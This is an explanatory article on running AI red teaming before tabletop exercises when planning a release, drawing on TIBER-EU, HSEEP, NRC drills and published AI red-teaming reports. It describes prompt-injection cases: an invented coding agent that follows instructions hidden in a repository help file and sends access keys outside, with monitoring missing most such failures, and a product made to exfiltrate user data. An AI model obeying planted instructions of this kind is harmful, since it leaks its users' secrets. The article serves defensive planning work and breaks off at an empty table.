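# Red teaming followed by tabletop exercises in planning the release of AI systems

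## What are a red team and a tabletop exercise, and what does each miss?

Red teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which the people responsible for a system say, step by step, what they would do as an imagined emergency unfolds. Armed forces, emergency planners and security departments have long used both, mostly separately. A developer preparing to release an AI system can run one after the other. The red team attacks the system and records its failures, and then the managers, engineers, lawyers and press officers who would have to deal with those failures in public discuss what they would do. The aim is to decide before release who will act, and how, when a known failure reaches users.

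A dispute at Microsoft shows what can happen when a finding has no agreed route to a decision. Shane Jones, an engineering manager there, tested Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, for months and collected more than 200 images that he found concerning, according to WHDH's *Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images*. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. OODA Loop's *Microsoft engineer warns company's AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights* reports that Jones began raising his results internally in December 2023, and that Microsoft acknowledged his concerns, would not withdraw the product and, by his account, referred him to OpenAI, which did not reply. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to take DALL-E 3 down and wrote to Microsoft's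 own board. He also filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission on 6 March 2024, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (2024). The tool stayed on the market, though Microsoft later updated some of its safety features, according to AIWI's case study *Shane Jones*.

The case is an imperfect illustration because the product was already public, Jones did his red teaming in his free time, and Microsoft did make a decision, to leave the tool up. But in looking for someone with the authority to switch it off, Jones was referred to another company and approached two boards of directors and a federal regulator.

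### The basic terms

Suppose an assigned red team attacks a similar image generator before release and gets a sexualised picture from the words "car accident" in three tries out of a hundred. The record of that failure, with the prompt, the model version and the rate, is a *finding*. The *blue team*, the people who defend the system and respond when something goes wrong, might add a filter that checks each picture before the user sees it. The filter is a *safeguard*, which is any measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. Filters miss some pictures, so the developer also wants a *contingency*, a response agreed in advance, with a trigger, an owner, an action and a time limit. For example, if users report more than ten such pictures in an hour, the duty manager might have to turn off all images of people within thirty minutes. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards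 and contingencies. Here it comes from the pictures that the filter misses, which can do harm before the duty manager acts, and from the chance that the duty manager doesn't respond in time.

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in that contingency talk it through. A *facilitator* presents the scenario, leads the discussion and controls the *injects*, new pieces of information (such as a journalist's call or a second wave of complaints) that force a decision. An *evaluator* takes notes against set criteria without joining in. An *after-action report* records what the exercise showed and lists corrections, each with an owner and a date. Nobody touches a live system during a tabletop exercise. A *drill* is a practical rehearsal of one response, such as the duty manager turning the feature off while a colleague times it.

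In a *staged deployment*, the developer releases the system to successively larger groups or with successively wider powers. A *gate* is the decision, made between stages, whether to advance, hold or go back.

### Where the two practices come from

Red teams descend from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. The US military was formally using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker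 against classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up red teams with the broader job of challenging planners' assumptions and guarding against groupthink. AI companies therefore inherited two meanings of the term, simulating an attacker and challenging assumptions, and some of the current debate is about which one they should have adopted.

The tabletop exercise in the form described here comes from emergency planning. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, Volume I* (2007) dates the first version of that doctrine to 2002. The programme, known as HSEEP, gave American agencies a common method for designing, running and evaluating exercises. Computer security soon had its own version. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*,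 wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it as Special Publication 800-84. US federal agencies at that time already had to exercise or test their contingency plans and their capacity to respond to incidents at least once a year. (A "contingency plan" in the NIST guide is a plan for recovering IT systems after a disruption, which is narrower than a contingency as defined above.)

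### What a discussion can test

The 2020 edition of the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* doctrine divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which people talk, and operations-based ones, in which they respond in real time. The NIST guide has fewer categories but adds one, the test, which applies only to equipment.

| Exercise in HSEEP | Family | What participants do | Nearest category in the NIST guide |
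|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Discussion | Hear an overview of plans and authorities, with little interaction | Training |
| Workshop | Discussion | Write a product together, such as a plan or procedure | None |
| Tabletop exercise | Discussion | Talk through problems that a scenario raises | Tabletop exercise |
| Game | Discussion | Make decisions under set rules, often in opposing teams, and see the consequences | None |
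| Drill | Operations | Carry out a single operation against an established standard | Test |
| Functional exercise | Operations | Do their jobs in a realistic setting, with movement of resources usually simulated | Functional exercise |
| Full-scale exercise | Operations | Mobilise real people and equipment, often across several agencies | The largest functional exercises |

The match in the last column is loose. A NIST test measures whether a system or component works, for example by cutting its power, while a HSEEP drill may measure the people who operate it. Grance and colleagues warn that conventions differ and that some practitioners call every discussion-based exercise a tabletop. The important distinction is between discussing a response and carrying it out.

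A tabletop takes two to eight hours by the NIST guide's estimate and needs little beyond a room and an experienced facilitator. It can reveal that two departments each expect the other to make the decision, that the plan names someone who has left the company, or that a lawyer and an engineer understand "suspend the service" differently. HSEEP asks facilitators to remind participants that they are deciding in a no-fault environment, which makes such gaps easier to admit.

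A tabletop exercise does not test whether the response works. If the head of operations says that her team could disable a feature in ten minutes, only a drill can measure how long it would take. Many organisations appear to have neither an estimate nor a measurement. *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), from the professional association ISACA, reports a survey of more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, in which 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA reported separately that only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. These are individuals' answers about their employers, and an auditor may not know of a procedure that the engineers have.

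The order of the two also matters. HSEEP recommends a series of exercises in which each builds on the last, and it lists clearly defined plans and procedures as a precondition for a drill. A company that has never agreed who is responsible for shutting down a system is therefore not ready to drill a shutdown.

### What AI red teaming covers, and the complaints about it

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as structured testing that looks for flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. In practice, testers try to make a model produce hate speech, weapon instructions, private data from its training set or insecure computer code. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by method. In 20, people wrote and judged the attacks by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI models. Another 14 used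 a search procedure that altered a prompt until an attack worked, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as a language that the model handles badly.

Their first complaint, which follows from that spread, is that one name covers activities with little in common. They also examined six red-teaming exercises that companies and others had made public, on systems from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. In two cases the red teaming lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. A developer that says it "red-teamed" its model could mean either. The executive order's definition does not help, because it doesn't specify who should take part, what resources they should have, or how anyone should record and manage the results.

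The second complaint concerns threat models. A threat model specifies which harms a test covers and which attackers it assumes, with what resources. Most of the six exercises had broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would range widely. But some testers, short of time, kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Some of the research papers assume an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assume one who can tamper with the training data. Feffer and colleagues add that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that they think nobody would accept, such as leaked personal data. They consider this misplaced effort, but their sorting is open to argument because it puts bomb-making instructions among the disputed harms.

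It was often hard to tell what happened after the attacks. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and none led to a decision against release. Fixes may have been enough, but the developers often did not specify them, and no standard existed for reporting whether a fix had worked, so outsiders could seldom check. Researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data told OpenAI and published 90 days later, and OpenAI changed the product only after publication. Feffer and colleagues also point to a problem of authority, which Jones encountered too. Conflicting interests may keep an internal red team from ever recommending against a release, while an external team that would do so usually has no power to block it. Their evidence consists of what companies chose to disclose about a handful of early systems,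 so it is best read as a record of past practice.

Majumdar and colleagues object instead that AI red teams look at the model and neglect everything around it. They want to restore the red team's role as professional doubter. They distinguish "micro-level" red teaming, which attacks the model, from "macro-level" red teaming, which questions the whole system through seven stages of its life, from the first idea (does this problem need AI at all?) to retirement. Several items they list for the later stages are organisational. Procedures for rolling back a bad update need testing, and incident plans written for ordinary IT may fail when staff cannot tell whether they face a security breach, a reliability fault or a safety problem.

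The diagnosis is convincing, at least for the kind of exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe. The remedy is harder to assess, because the paper offers an argument and a framework but no comparison in which the wider kind of red teaming found more than the narrow kind. The paper also acknowledges that methods from cyber security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. The two critiques are also in tension, because the term already covers too much and the broader view would extend it to governance reviews and product strategy. The alternative is to keep "red team" for the people who attack the system and to examine the organisation by another method, most obviously a tabletop exercise.

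### Where each method stops

A red team's finding shows that a failure can occur under the conditions of the test. Even flawless red teaming does not measure how often the failure would occur among ordinary users, who type different things. It also does not cover the hours after the first complaint, including who hears of it, whether that person is allowed to act, and what the company tells its customers.

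A tabletop exercise may prepare a team for the wrong emergency. Without red-team findings to draw on, the scenario's writer has to guess how the system will fail. The guess may be a failure that this product cannot produce, or one that the existing plan already handles well. Adding detail does not correct a wrong guess, and Grance and colleagues recommend a short scenario because participants given a long, elaborate one often spend more time dissecting it than on the decisions they came to practise.

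The scenario for the exercise can come from the red team's findings, with the test run first, as in European rules for security testing in finance. Participants then can't object that the scenario is invented and the system would never do such a thing. But the exercise will also miss whatever the red team missed. If the testers spent their time on whatever was easiest to break, the managers will rehearse those failures.

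## Why test first and hold the exercise afterwards?

When the scenario comes from a red team's findings, participants can't dismiss it as invented, and they learn which safeguards they can't rely on. Suppose the managers of the image generator hold the exercise before anyone has attacked it. When the facilitator announces that sexualised pictures are reaching users, the head of engineering replies that the filter would have caught them, and nobody can show that she is wrong. If a red team had got twenty such pictures past the filter the week before, the managers would have to decide what to do without relying on it.

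Test findings may also persuade senior managers to attend the exercise. A manager can easily send a deputy to discuss an imaginary failure, but it is harder to do that when the failure happened in her own product and she will have to answer for it. This is a plausible guess, and vendors use it to sell exercises. IBM's *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* advertises a service in which the company's testers gather information about a client, try to get past its defences and use the findings as the "backbone" of a crisis exercise for executives and technical staff together. IBM argues that technical tests and tabletop exercises otherwise operate in isolation. The offer suggests that a large vendor expects to find buyers for the combination, but IBM gives no client results to show whether it works.

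Ackerman and Clifford (2021), in *Red teaming and crisis preparedness*, argue for including an adversary in crisis exercises. They say that ordinary simulations are prone to distortions in how people think and how organisations behave, and that exercises should therefore include several perspectives and explicit challenges to the status quo. (For example, whoever wrote the crisis plan may be reluctant to write a scenario that defeats it.) This argument alone does not show that testing should come first, because an organisation could have a colleague play the attacker during the exercise. A prior test adds evidence that the attack works on this particular system.

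### The European sequence for banks

European finance has the clearest formal precedent for testing first. Under the European Central Bank's (ECB) framework for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER-EU), testers try to break into a bank, an insurer or a payment system while it is serving customers. The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), incorporates the testing rules of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo such tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details and follows TIBER-EU's method. Firms are normally tested once every three years because the tests are expensive, and no firm passes or fails.

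Inside the bank, only the board and a small control team know about the test. The control team sets the scope, selects the testers, manages the risk to live systems and keeps the test secret. All other staff and the bank's outside IT suppliers form the blue team, which defends the bank without knowing that the attack is a test. According to the Commission, the test is kept secret because security staff who knew about it would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result.

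A *test manager* from the public authority follows every stage and approves the main documents. The test manager does not run the test and is not responsible for its outcome, but can declare the test invalid if the bank breaks the mandatory rules or if somebody cheats. The bank may then continue the test for its own benefit, but other authorities will not recognise the result.

Before the attack, an outside intelligence firm studies who might target this bank and proposes scenarios, from which the head of the control team picks at least three. One of the three may look ahead to possible future threats instead of following known ones. The red team then has at least twelve weeks to reach agreed targets, called *flags*. The Commission bases that minimum on earlier TIBER-EU tests, since the testers need time to get in, move through the bank's systems and get out. If a defence holds, the control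 team can give the testers a *leg-up*, such as access to the internal network, so that they can still test the later stages. The testers log every action and every leg-up.

The control team has to work to keep the test secret for twelve weeks. When staff notice the intrusion, the control team can explain it away as a local security test or tell the red team to pause until the alarm subsides. It also has to contain the bank's response, because a blue team that believes the attack is real might shut down a vital system or call the police. If the test can no longer be kept secret, the test manager can let the two sides continue openly as a last resort. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the defenders report each detection to the testers and then let them continue.

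After the attack phase, the steps follow in this order.

| Step | Deadline | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the blue team | When the attack phase has ended | Head of the control team |
| Red team's report | 4 weeks after the attack phase | Red team |
| Blue team's report | 10 weeks after the attack phase | Blue team |
| Replay | 10 weeks after the attack phase | Both teams and the control team, with the test manager if feasible |
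| Purple team exercise | 10 weeks after the attack phase | Both teams and the control team |
| Summary report and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that the two teams' reports are complete | The bank, which submits both to the authority |

A bank that uses all the time allowed will therefore deliver its remediation plan at least thirty weeks after the attack began.

The red team reports which flags it reached and missed, which routes worked and failed, and any leg-ups it received. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also asks for a lay summary for the board of directors. The red team estimates what it could have done with more time and how skilled an attacker would have needed to be to succeed. A test that imitates a hostile state may show, for example, that an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have succeeded.

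Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the blue team then writes its own report, comparing its actions with the red team's timeline and explaining why the bank's controls missed some of the red team's steps. The blue team may reject a finding if it gives reasons. It may also accept a finding but refuse the recommended fix, since outsiders may not know that a repair is already under way or that a control would not work in this bank. The report ends with a list of topics for the joint exercise.

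In the *replay*, the two teams go through each scenario step by step along the agreed timeline. The testers explain what they did, the defenders ask questions, and together they discuss possible fixes and how much further the attack could have gone.

The joint exercise that follows is called "purple" because the red and blue teams work together. By law, it must cover topics that both teams have identified, based on the weaknesses found in the test and, where relevant, on issues the test could not cover. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) lists a tabletop discussion as one of three forms the exercise may take, alone or in combination. The other two are repeating the planned attacks on live systems and trying new ones there. So the rules require a joint exercise based on findings, but the bank does not have to include a tabletop.

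### What the tabletop discussion adds

Unlike the replay, a tabletop discussion can cover attacks that didn't take place. The participants might ask what would have happened if the red team had succeeded by a route that the bank blocked, or had turned to a related system outside the agreed scope. They can also follow the consequences of an attack much further than a test can. The testers must not intentionally interrupt the bank's critical functions, so they can't encrypt a payment system to see how long the bank takes to recover. In a discussion, the facilitator can announce that the system has been encrypted. The ECB gives restoring the business after a ransomware attack as an example.

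The discussion also suits senior managers and the people who run the affected parts of the business. They would get little from comparing log entries, but they would decide whether to suspend payments or what to tell customers. The ECB recommends the tabletop form partly because it can include them, and warns that such a mixed group needs thorough planning and moderation. It also suggests that banks reuse the scenarios in separate crisis simulations. A bank that holds only the purple team exercise may never have rehearsed the decisions its top managers would make.

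The remediation plan comes last, so both exercises can still change it. For each finding, the bank must describe the shortcoming and its root cause, propose measures in order of priority with expected completion dates, name the staff or functions responsible, and state the risk of doing nothing. Where relevant, it must also state the risks the measures would create. The AI red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined often ended without any public account of the fixes, so AI developers could usefully borrow this part of the European sequence.

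### Holding the exercise first

Force-on-force inspections at American nuclear power plants use the reverse order. In these inspections, a mock adversary force attacks a plant with simulated weapons, and the plant's guards try to stop it from reaching equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led these inspections, with each plant due for one every three years. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, its specialists first hold tabletop drills on a mock-up of the site, testing the security plan against a series of attacks. They then plan the live attacks "armed with information from the table-top drills".

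NRC staff describe the timetable in a 2026 background paper. Inspectors spend a first week on site touring the plant, assessing its written protective strategy and running the tabletop drills. At the end of that week, they give their scenarios to the mock adversary force. Over the next two weeks, the attackers rehearse, and the plant can object to anything in the scenarios that it considers unrealistic. The inspectors then return for the live exercises. The plant is told the date in advance for safety, and so that it has time to organise two sets of guards, one to fight the mock attack and the other to protect the site (NRC, 2013).

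This arrangement is part of the NRC-led inspections, which are ending. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' approval of a revised programme, and *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading the drills by 2028 and instead observe the plants' own drills.

Unlike the tabletop exercise described so far, this drill mainly helps the inspectors decide where to attack, though it also covers the part that police and emergency officials would play. The inspectors can use it this way because a nuclear plant has walls, guard posts and a written defence plan, and because the regulator defines the threat that the plant must be able to defeat. An expert looking at a model of the site can spot an approach that no guard covers. Even so, the NRC's staff report that live exercises still reveal weaknesses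 that are hard to see in security plans and other documents.

A discussion beforehand would reveal less with an AI model. No one at Microsoft could have predicted the "car accident" pictures from a design document. Planners can still meet to decide which harms matter most and which product functions the testers should focus on. TIBER-EU includes such a meeting, where the control team, the test manager, the intelligence firm and the red team discuss the candidate scenarios. The nuclear inspections end with the plant's critique of its own performance, which the inspectors evaluate. In practice, both fields plan the attack in discussion, carry it out and discuss the results. They differ mainly in which of the two discussions they call a tabletop and in whether the defenders know about the attack in advance.

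### What testing first costs

The main drawback of testing first is that the exercise misses whatever the red team missed, and it may even give false reassurance about those gaps. Suppose the testers got the image generator to produce many sexualised pictures but never tried to make it forge a politician's photograph. The managers would then spend their afternoon on sexualised pictures, and they might leave more confident about election fakes than before, because the testers had reported none.

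TIBER-EU widens the exercise in several ways. Leg-ups, which are help given to the red team, let the test continue past a defence that held. The red team also estimates what it could have done with more time, so participants can discuss more than the recorded attack. The two teams can put untested matters on the agenda, and the test manager may add topics. But most of these additions come from people who planned, carried out or faced the attack, so anything none of them thought of will probably be left out. An AI developer could spend part of the exercise on a failure that the red team did not find, chosen by somebody who has not read the red team's report.

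Testing first also strains goodwill, because the defenders have just learned that the intruders they were fighting, or had failed to notice, were testers working for their own employer. The ECB warns that a blue team may struggle to move from a defensive attitude to a cooperative one, and it asks the red team to lead by example and acknowledge what the defenders did well. Participants in an exercise on an invented failure have less to be defensive about. If a developer's own engineers built the filter that failed, testing first could make the discussion more realistic but less candid.

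Testing first also takes time, and some problems can be found without it. If nobody in a company knows who may withdraw a product, a two-hour discussion of an invented scenario will show this, and months of red teaming beforehand would add nothing. The NRC made a similar choice after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It had suspended its live exercises because guards and inspectors were fully occupied. In the summer of 2002 it ran tabletop drills, which needed fewer people, at seven sites, and it resumed the live exercises in February 2003.

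As a compromise, a developer could hold a short tabletop first to establish who decides what and which harms worry the managers most, then have the red team test the system, and then hold the main exercise on the findings. Senior people would have to attend twice. The first discussion may also steer the testers towards whatever the managers already fear, so the red team needs some freedom to ignore it. If a company has never held such an exercise, the early session is probably worth the little time it takes. If the managers will give only one afternoon, it's better spent after the test, when they can discuss something the system has been shown to do.

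### What carries over to an AI model

Much of the European procedure after the attack does not depend on the target being a bank, and would work for an AI model with little change. A developer can ask its red team to record failed attacks as well as successful ones, and can have the engineers respond in writing before anyone meets. It can also let the engineers dispute findings and propose topics for the exercise.

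Leg-ups also carry over well. If a filter stops every attack in the time available, the developer can switch it off so the testers can see what the model produces without it. The managers can then discuss what happens when somebody gets past the filter, using real examples of the output.

When a bank's test is replayed, the two teams can agree on what happened because the logs record a single sequence of events. But if an image generator fails three times in a hundred, repeating the prompt once in front of the engineers would probably show nothing wrong. The testers would have to run the prompt many times on the same version of the model and report how often it failed. They can do this on a private copy before release, when no customer is at risk, so they don't need many of the European safeguards for live systems. They also don't need a twelve-week minimum, which allows time to break into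 a guarded network and get out again.

Keeping the blue team unaware makes little sense before release, when there are no users to protect and no complaints to answer, and the engineers who will defend the system may have given the testers access themselves. An automatic filter also does the same thing whether or not its makers know about the test. Secrecy matters when testing people, such as the moderators who read users' reports or the engineer on call at night, but a developer can test them under realistic conditions only once the system has some real users. The developer would then need its own version of a control team, with the authority to stop a false alarm before it reached the press. A tabletop exercise is no substitute because its participants already know that something has gone wrong, so it does not test whether a moderator at work would notice.

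TIBER-EU also assumes an attacker, and its scenarios start from the groups that might want to rob or disrupt a particular bank. An AI model can do harm when nobody is attacking it, as when an ordinary user types "car accident" and expects a picture of a car. Intelligence about hostile groups would not have predicted that failure. A developer therefore can't use TIBER-EU's method of choosing scenarios unchanged, although it may still suit risks from deliberate misuse.

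The test manager's role is the hardest part to copy. In European finance, the test manager approves the plan before the attack starts and works for an authority that can refuse to recognise a badly run test. If a developer adopts the sequence voluntarily, without an outside test manager, the same company will set the scope, accept the reports and judge whether it ran the test properly.

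## How do rounds of red teaming become exercise scenarios?

A red team usually attacks an AI system several times while the developer is still building it. The first rounds may test only the model, the trained program that produces text or pictures. The developer then adds safeguards and finally connects the model to the files, search tools and user accounts of a finished product. By then some of the early failures will be gone, and there may be new ones that nobody could have found by testing the model alone. The exercise writer therefore has to know which version of the system each finding came from.

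### From the bare model to the whole product

Attacking the bare model shows what it can produce without restraints. An early documented case is OpenAI's work on GPT-4, a language model released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and gave them successive versions to attack. The report counts more than 50 experts, while *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the number as 41. The experts struggled to get useful results from the raw model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word. The published comparison therefore starts with "GPT-4-early", a version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and that named websites when asked where to buy unlicensed guns.

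Such results show managers how bad the outcome could be if the safeguards failed. But Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that these results date quickly, because the developer may have improved the model or added safeguards by the time anyone reads them. An early version may also be less capable than the released one, so its failures can understate the danger.

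Once the safeguards are in, the red team can look for what still gets past them. "GPT-4-launch", the version with safeguards, declined the question about guns. But when a tester asked for a hateful sentence about Jews that Twitter would not remove, it still wrote a politer statement of strong dislike. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar round in which Microsoft's AI red team spent two weeks testing the language model phi-4, posing as both ordinary and hostile users. The team found several risky behaviours, and the developers trained the model further to reduce them. The testers also tried character strings that a search procedure had generated to defeat an older model. These did not work on phi-4, so a successful attack on one model is weak evidence that the attack will work on its successor.

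The last round before release covers the whole product. Microsoft's staff first attacked GPT-4 without any Microsoft safeguards, then tested Bing Chat, the company's first product to use the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 50 of them attacked Bing Chat in weekly sprints, with safeguards in place. They started from a list of known risks and found new ones.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of failures that only a test of the whole system could reveal. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to get an application to reveal the names of its internal functions. They then used planted instructions to make it write a script that called those functions, which sent private user data out of the system when run. Another weakness was unrelated to the language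 model. A video application contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing tool, so an attacker could upload a specially made file and reach the company's internal network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm that could occur and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and the possible harms differ greatly between these uses. They also found that simple methods often worked as well as elaborate mathematical ones, so a red team that has tried only sophisticated attacks may have missed the most likely attacks.

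Even in the product round, the red team may be able to show that a failure occurs but not whether anyone would notice it, which matters for the exercise. Ahmad and colleagues note that a version tested before release may lack the detection and enforcement measures that the developer runs on the live service. A developer can narrow this gap by running its real monitoring during the last round.

### The coding agent and its finding

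This example and its figures are invented. A developer plans to release a *coding agent*, a program that uses a language model to read and change a customer's code and run commands. The developer will release it first to its own employees, then to selected customers, who will run 2 million sessions a month, and then to everyone, at 50 million sessions a month. The agent works in *repositories*, where programmers keep a project's files, and many of those files come from strangers. It can also read the customer's *access keys*, which, like passwords, let programs into databases and other services.

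During the product round, a tester hides an instruction in the help file of a repository. In 20 of 500 sessions, the agent follows the instruction and sends test keys to an outside address. Bullwinkel and colleagues have used this kind of attack to extract private data from several products. It works because language models have trouble separating their user's instructions from the text they are processing.

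A finding has to make sense to people who did not see the attack before it can become a scenario. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt and output, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for choosing that level. OpenAI has used such records to build automatic tests, but someone writing an exercise needs more detail. Microsoft's scheme adds who triggers the failure, whether an attacker or an ordinary user, and the weakness that makes it possible. The ECB requires testers to describe what the impact would have been without the limits of a test. Neither scheme has an entry for whether the harm can be undone, which managers will need to know to decide how fast to act.

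| What to record | Entry for the coding agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Agent version 0.9 with internet access; instruction hidden in a help file; user asked for a routine update |
| Who can trigger it | Anyone able to edit a file that the agent reads |
| Success rate | 20 of 500 sessions |
| Effort | One tester, two days, no special tools |
| Whether monitoring noticed | Alerts in 3 of the 20 failures |
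| Harm | Test keys left the system; real keys would have opened a customer's database |
| Whether the harm can be undone | The customer can cancel the keys, but nobody can recall copied data |

Measuring the success rate takes repeated trials, because a model's output varies. When Microsoft's testers examined an image generator for gender bias, they ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The entry on monitoring has to come from the blue team's logs, because a tester can't see which alerts the attack set off.

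### When to freeze the version

The developer responds to the finding by limiting the agent to an approved list of internet addresses. The red team then repeats the attack 3,000 times without a failure, which is encouraging but does not prove the failure is gone. The result also applies only to the version the team tested.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, ran into this limit when it tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources. ARC found the early versions it tested ineffective at the task. It never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the released model.

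It makes sense for a developer to freeze the system after repairing serious findings and before the final repeat trials. The developer can't freeze it before the first round, because the point of the early rounds is to change it. The frozen version should stay in place until the exercise is over. It includes the model, the developer's standing instructions to it, the filters, the monitoring, the agent's permissions and any third-party software such as FFmpeg. For the coding agent, it also includes the list of approved addresses, because an engineer who adds one for a customer's convenience may reopen the route that the repair closed.

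If somebody finds an urgent flaw during the freeze, the developer should repair it anyway, have the red team rerun the attacks that the repair could affect, and correct the scenario. Repairs can also create new problems. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), written for Australia's defence science agency, describes participants who changed their procedures after one exercise, then used another to check that the changes had closed the gaps without opening new ones.

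### Choosing the scenarios

A red team may deliver dozens of findings, but an afternoon exercise can cover perhaps two or three scenarios. For TIBER-EU tests, the ECB (2025) requires at least one scenario in which a service goes down, one in which data become unreliable and one in which secrets leak. That rule is for deciding what to attack. Choosing scenarios for managers to discuss requires a somewhat different rule, because some serious failures leave them little to decide.

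One simple method is to score each finding from 1 to 3 for severity, for how hard it is to detect and for how hard it is to undo, then drop those with the lowest severity and rank the rest by total score. The leaked keys score 3 on all three, for a total of 9. If the red team also found that the agent sometimes writes code with a subtle security hole, that might score 2 for severity, 3 for detection and 2 for undoing, for a total of 7. An agent that deletes a customer's database does severe damage, but the customer notices at once and can restore a backup, so this finding scores 3, 1 and 1. It would make a better drill than a discussion, since the useful question is how long the restoration takes.

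Detection matters so much because, when monitoring misses a failure, the company learns of it late, from outsiders who know only some of the facts. If the harm is also permanent, waiting for better information makes things worse. Managers disagree most about such cases, and they should argue about them before release.

The scores are rough, so two people should assign them separately and then discuss any large differences. A dramatic demonstration can distort the ranking, since one common error of judgement that Kardos and Dexter list is thinking an event more likely because it is easy to imagine. The method deliberately leaves out likelihood, because a red team's success rate does not show how often anyone will attempt the attack, so unlikely disasters may fill the top of the list. The record of effort can partly correct for this. If two findings have equal totals, a failure that one tester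 produced in two days should rank above one that took a specialist team a month.

The developer should reserve one scenario for something the red team could not test. TIBER-EU's optional forward-looking scenario, "scenario-X", is a partial precedent, although the red team carries that one out, while the reserved scenario is only discussed. For the coding agent, the reserved scenario could be a shutdown that itself does harm. Nobody can test before release what happens if the developer switches the agent off during thousands of customers' sessions, and some customers might be left with half-finished changes to systems that the public is using.

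### From a finding to a chain of events

The coding-agent finding stops when some worthless test keys reach an outside address, and an exercise has to continue from there. Red teams in TIBER-EU do something similar when they estimate how much further they could have gone, and the ECB treats those estimates as expert judgement. Because the exercise scenario starts with a real failure, participants may forget that the later steps are judgements rather than test results and accept them as equally well supported.

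The writer can prevent this by marking every link as *observed*, *extrapolated* or *assumed*. An observed link happened in a test. An extrapolated link follows from an observation by reasoning that a specialist can explain and defend. An assumed link has no evidence, and the writer includes it because the scenario would stop without it. The marks also make it easier to do a "key assumptions check", one of Kardos and Dexter's five core techniques for red teaming.

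| Link in the chain | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hides an instruction in a free software package that many customers use | Extrapolated | The red team used its own repository, but outsiders can propose changes to many public packages |
| The instruction gets past the repair | Assumed | The known attack failed in all 3,000 repeat trials, and nobody has found one that works |
| The agent sends a customer's keys to the attacker | Observed, before the repair | 20 of 500 sessions |
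| Monitoring raises no alert | Extrapolated | It missed 17 of the 20 failures and has not changed since |
| The attacker copies the customer's data | Extrapolated | The test keys had the same permissions as real ones |

The head of engineering will probably object to the second row, with some justification, because the repair has held every time. Testing first loses part of its advantage here, since the scenario now depends on an invented step. The facilitator can reply that the 3,000 trials repeated one attack and that a real attacker would try others. Bullwinkel and colleagues would go further, since they hold that one must assume a model given untrusted text can produce any output. The developer could also give the red team another week to look for a way past the repair. If the team found one, the step would be observed rather than invented, and the agent would go back for more work before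 anybody held an exercise.

A chain with one assumed link can still teach participants a lot about their own response. If two assumed links are adjacent, the writer has probably moved too far from the findings and should shorten the chain.

### Four injects

The company would discover the chain of events in nearly reverse order. It would first hear from a customer whose data somebody had copied, and would find the planted instruction much later. The injects should follow the order of discovery.

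The scenario takes place in the second stage of the release. Customers start 2 million sessions a month at that stage, or about 2,800 an hour on average, so the participants can work out how many sessions would start during a delay. After release to everyone, customers would start about 69,000 an hour.

| Scenario time | Inject | Who receives it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
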